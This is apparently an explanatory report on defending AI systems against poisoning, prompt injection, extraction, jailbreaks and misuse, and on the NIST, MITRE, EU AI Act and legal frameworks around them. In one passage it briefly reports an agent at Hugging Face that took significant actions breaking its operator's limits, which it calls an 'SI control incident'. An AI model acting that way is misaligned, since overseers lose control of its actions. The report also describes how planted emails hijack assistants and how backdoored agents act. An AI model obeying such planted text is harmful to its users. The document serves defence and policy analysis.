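| Generative misuse | Account monitoring, identity checks, precautions outside the model | People who poison web pages or plant emails don't need an account |

For each file in a training set, the publisher can list a web address and a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that anyone who downloads the data recompute the checksums, which reveals whether an attacker has taken over a listed address and changed the file. But a matching checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher listed it, so a file that was poisoned before then will pass.

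Poisoned documents are hard to find in a very large collection, so some defences try to limit their effect instead. One splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to force a tie. Each document goes to only one model, so the result is guaranteed to hold against fewer than 20 poisoned documents, but not against the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Each model also learns from only a hundredth of the data.

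Adversarial training makes the assistant less likely to obey an instruction planted through prompt injection, and limited permissions reduce the damage when it does. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions. In Ana's case, a model without any tools could read her incoming mail and return only the sender, the date and one of five categories. The model that can send mail would see those fields but not the text. A planted instruction could still put an email in the wrong category, but it couldn't get a password-reset message forwarded. However, the assistant could no longer answer questions that people ask in their emails.

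Limited permissions also help against poisoning, because a backdoored agent can't run a malicious script without command-line access. They do nothing to stop the fraudster, who copies the assistant's text and sends it from another account.

Rate limits slow down extraction, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around them. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June 2026 used so many accounts that each averaged only about 27 exchanges a day, a rate that many office workers match. A provider therefore has to look for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared payment details or similar prompts. Rate limits can also hinder someone who is still searching for a prompt injection that works, but not someone who already has one.

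The most useful protection against misuse may lie outside the model. The finance worker deceived by a faked video call could have phoned a colleague on a known number, a check that works whether the criminals use a deepfake or an actor. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that defenders against hacking can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do. They also discuss watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model's output, but no known watermark survives every attempt to remove it.

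Account monitoring lets a provider ban a malicious customer, and identity checks make it harder for that customer to come back. Neither works on an open model that runs on the fraudster's own computer. They also wouldn't help Ana, whose account activity is normal until the assistant reads the planted email, and banning her would punish the victim.

### Choosing a measure

A test result can also be good evidence about one threat and almost none about another. Robust accuracy is how often a model still answers correctly when somebody alters its input within a stated limit. It suits face recognition but not phishing emails that a model writes on request, because those have no correct label to preserve. The attack success rate is how often an attacker achieves a particular goal. It suits prompt injection if the testers state the goal, the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge.

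For misuse, the important quantity is how much the model adds to what a person could already do. Researchers call this uplift, and a simple version is

$$U=\Pr(\text{task done}\mid\text{with the model})-\Pr(\text{task done}\mid\text{without it})$$

Suppose 10 of 100 beginners can write working malware with a search engine, 15 can with a model that has safeguards, and 40 can with the safeguards removed. The model's uplift over the search engine is 5 percentage points with safeguards and 30 without them, so the safeguards prevent most of it.

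Attack success can be high when uplift is low, and the reverse. A jailbreak that works every time gives no uplift if the answer is wrong or available in any library. A low attack success rate is also poor evidence that a model is useless to criminals, because even a model that resists every jailbreak may give considerable uplift through requests its developer permits.

Uplift is harder to measure because it requires human participants, whose abilities vary. In an experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and the others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. With such small groups, the experiment could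 easily have missed a modest effect. GPT-4 is also old by now, so the experiment is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about current models.

Whatever the measure, a test result applies only to the time of the test. Vassilev and colleagues note that tests can underestimate what attackers could achieve with more time, resources or luck, and they recommend continuing to test after release. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously.

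### A 1% risk, repeated

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but it can become a high risk if the attacker keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attacks puts the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}=1-0.366\approx 63\%$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. To keep it below 1% over 100 attempts, the developer has to reduce the success rate of a single attempt to about 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, if no attack succeeds in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a successful attack. After 300 such tests, the rate could still be 1%, which means a 63% chance of at least one success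 in 100 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. In every case, the average success rate on the first attempt is 1%.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 63% |
| Half of all assistants fail 2% of the time and half never fail, and the attacker targets one assistant | 43% |
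| One assistant in 100 always fails and the rest never do, and the attacker targets one assistant | 1% |
| The attacker learns, and the success rate doubles after 50 failures | 78% |
| The provider closes the account after ten attempts | 10% |

When assistants differ in this way, the simple formula overstates the risk to any one of them. But the attacker may not care which assistant fails, and in the third row, sending one email to each of 100 randomly chosen assistants brings the chance of at least one success back to 63%.

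If the model's settings remove randomness, the same prompt may produce the same answer every time, so repeating it would not help an attacker. An attacker who rewords the prompt after each refusal gets new chances to succeed and may learn from the failures. A useful test therefore reports success rates after different numbers of attempts, and separates repeated attacks on one target from single attacks on many.

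### How NIST and MITRE draw the lines

NIST is writing guidance that separates attacks on AI from attacks that use it. In the preliminary draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas:

- **Secure** covers the protection of an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
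- **Defend** covers the use of AI for security work, such as sorting through alerts.
- **Thwart** covers resilience against attackers who use AI.

Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection come under Secure, and a phishing email written with a chatbot comes under Thwart. Thwart deals only with cybersecurity, so it leaves out other generative misuse, such as fake nude images and most propaganda. It is also mainly for the organisations that criminals attack. They can train their staff and fix their software, but only the provider can close the criminal's chatbot account.

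Megas and colleagues also use "adversarial training" in another sense. Under Defend, they list "adversarial training and simulation", which means using AI to run realistic exercises for security staff. A manager who chose this training to protect a model would have better-prepared staff, but the model would be as vulnerable as before.

The guidance isn't finished. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later in 2026. It has since renamed the draft the Cyber SI Profile, because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". One theme of the January workshop was the need for consistent terms (Megas, Cuthill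 and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them.

An agent that goes wrong by itself, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, fits neither the category of attack nor that of misuse. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls this an "SI control incident". The term applies when an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take, so it would not apply if a planted email had caused the same actions. The difference matters in an investigation because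 a control incident calls for better containment of the agent, while a planted email calls for a search for whoever planted it.

At the start of an investigation, nobody may know whether an incident was an attack on an AI system or a misuse of one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) therefore announces a report that treats attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Responders need a single point of contact, even if they later need different remedies.

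MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps two catalogues. ATT&CK lists methods that intruders have used against ordinary computer systems. ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, lists methods for attacking AI systems. Its case studies include the poisoning of Tay and the evasion of Proofpoint's email filter. Using a chatbot to prepare an intrusion belongs in ATT&CK, which has had an entry for obtaining AI tools since 2024.

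A single operation can appear in both ATT&CK and ATLAS. A group might use a chatbot to research a company (ATT&CK), plant instructions that make the company's assistant reveal a password (ATLAS), and then use the password to move between machines (ATT&CK). ATLAS also includes ordinary methods from ATT&CK, such as phishing, so an entry in ATLAS doesn't prove that anybody attacked a model. Defenders can use the two catalogues together to check that they have covered every step, but shouldn't use them to classify the whole operation.

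### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the security of high-risk systems and for the dangers of the largest models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Article 15 of the Act requires such systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data or components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality, which are roughly the main topics of adversarial machine learning.

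The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it probably covers a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, because the CV is an input designed to make the screening system err. It less clearly covers a jailbreak by an authorised user, since it is about "unauthorised third parties".

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. The Act's introductory text lists help with weapons and hacking as possible risks. Testers therefore attack the model partly to learn what a misuser could get from it, and they need to measure uplift as well as attack success. The Act doesn't require adversarial training here, so a provider that finds a weakness could instead add a filter, restrict access or delay the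 release.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The table lists the affected provisions with their dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of the largest general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
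| Article 15, for listed high-risk uses such as CV sorting | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The ban on systems that make sexual images targets misuse by prohibiting a type of product, so making such a product more robust would not make it legal.

It is still unclear how much security Article 15 requires. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. A developer whose classifier keeps 75% accuracy under attack can't yet look up whether that is enough. The Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to a code of practice, but only a harmonised standard gives them a legal presumption that they comply.

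### Is a jailbreak a security bug?

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. AI companies disagree about whether a jailbreak qualifies. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the bounty it launched in 2023, on the grounds that they are not faults that engineers can fix individually. Google excluded them from its AI bounty in October 2025 and asked people to report them through the product, so that its safety teams could look for patterns across many reports. Google does pay for attacks that make a product take an unauthorised action or leak a user's data.

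Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks, but only serious ones. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards on many dangerous questions, and in 2025 it offered up to $25,000 in a test of new filters. OpenAI has run similar contests about biological weapons. The companies are therefore closer in practice than their rules suggest. They generally don't want to pay for every prompt that produces mildly offensive text, but some will pay for a method that reliably produces dangerous instructions.

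There are good reasons for the exclusion. Anyone can reword an old jailbreak, so a bounty could attract thousands of near-identical reports. A security team can usually confirm that a flaw exposes somebody's files, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the developer's policy, and experts disagreed even about the June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

However, a jailbreak defeats a control the developer installed on purpose, and hackers use jailbreaks. A company that pays only for leaked files will also learn less about weaknesses that endanger people outside it.

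The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection makes the question easier. When an injection forwards Ana's mail, someone else has misused her account, much as they might through an ordinary security flaw. OpenAI drew roughly this distinction in March 2026, when it opened a separate bounty for safety problems. It pays for reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent, but not for general jailbreaks. The hijack must also work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that rarely work and are dangerous only when sent to many people.

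Companies commonly promise not to sue people who follow a bounty programme's rules, so a researcher whose work is out of scope may lose legal protection as well as payment.

### Computer-crime law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has permission to send it prompts, and lawyers disagree about whether tricking the model exceeds their authorised access.

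Those who think that lying to a chatbot is not unauthorised access can rely on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer who was allowed to use a licence plate database had looked up a plate in exchange for money, which was not a permitted purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that depended on whether that part of the computer was open to him, not on his motive. On this reading, a customer who lies to a chatbot breaks the terms of service but does not access anything that was closed to them.

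The opposing argument is that safeguards are gates and a jailbreak gets past them. The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical or could also be a rule in a contract. The argument is strongest when the jailbreak reveals stored information, such as another customer's files. It is weaker when the model writes a new answer to a forbidden question, because the user hasn't gained access to anything that already existed. A safeguard that lets through one in ten identical requests is also hard to describe as a gate that is "down".

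The attacker who plants an email for Ana's assistant is in a much worse legal position. They have no permission to read her mailbox, and going through her assistant doesn't give them any. Poisoning may fall under another part of the same law, which covers people who knowingly transmit code or information and intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. An artist who uses Nightshade could argue that they only published a picture, and that the company chose to download it.

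In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It alleged that Pathway had used a doctor's identification number to get access and then used prompt injection to extract the service's system prompt. A court could treat the two acts differently, because using a false credential is a more familiar form of unauthorised access than using a misleading prompt.

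In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to the agent's access, but Amazon had not, and the judge found that Amazon was likely to win its claim under the same act. An appeals court then put the order on hold. The case shows that a user's consent may not be enough when the owner of the computer objects. It doesn't settle the legal status of jailbreaks, because Perplexity had not tricked a model.

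Researchers who test models in good faith face the same uncertainty. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers every jailbreak. If companies insist that a jailbreak isn't a security flaw, a researcher who looks for one may not be doing security research as the policy defines it. Someone who tests a model for racial bias has an even weaker claim to the policy's protection.

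In March 2024 more than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testing. They argued that fear of lawsuits and account bans discouraged it. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a criminal who is caught can claim to be a researcher, as UNC2814 claimed to be an auditor. They therefore usually attach conditions to a promise of protection, such as reporting the flaw promptly and taking no more data than necessary.

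In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused a related request from researchers, who wanted an exemption from the ban on bypassing technical protections so that they could study bias and other faults in generative models. The Office concluded that their difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt to authorise good-faith AI testing. It protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it.

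Some European governments have gone further. In December 2025 Portugal changed its cybercrime law to exempt good-faith security research that meets conditions, including prompt reporting and no improper financial gain. That month the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Both measures concern security research in general, so somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot would still have to show that the weakness they were looking for was a security flaw.
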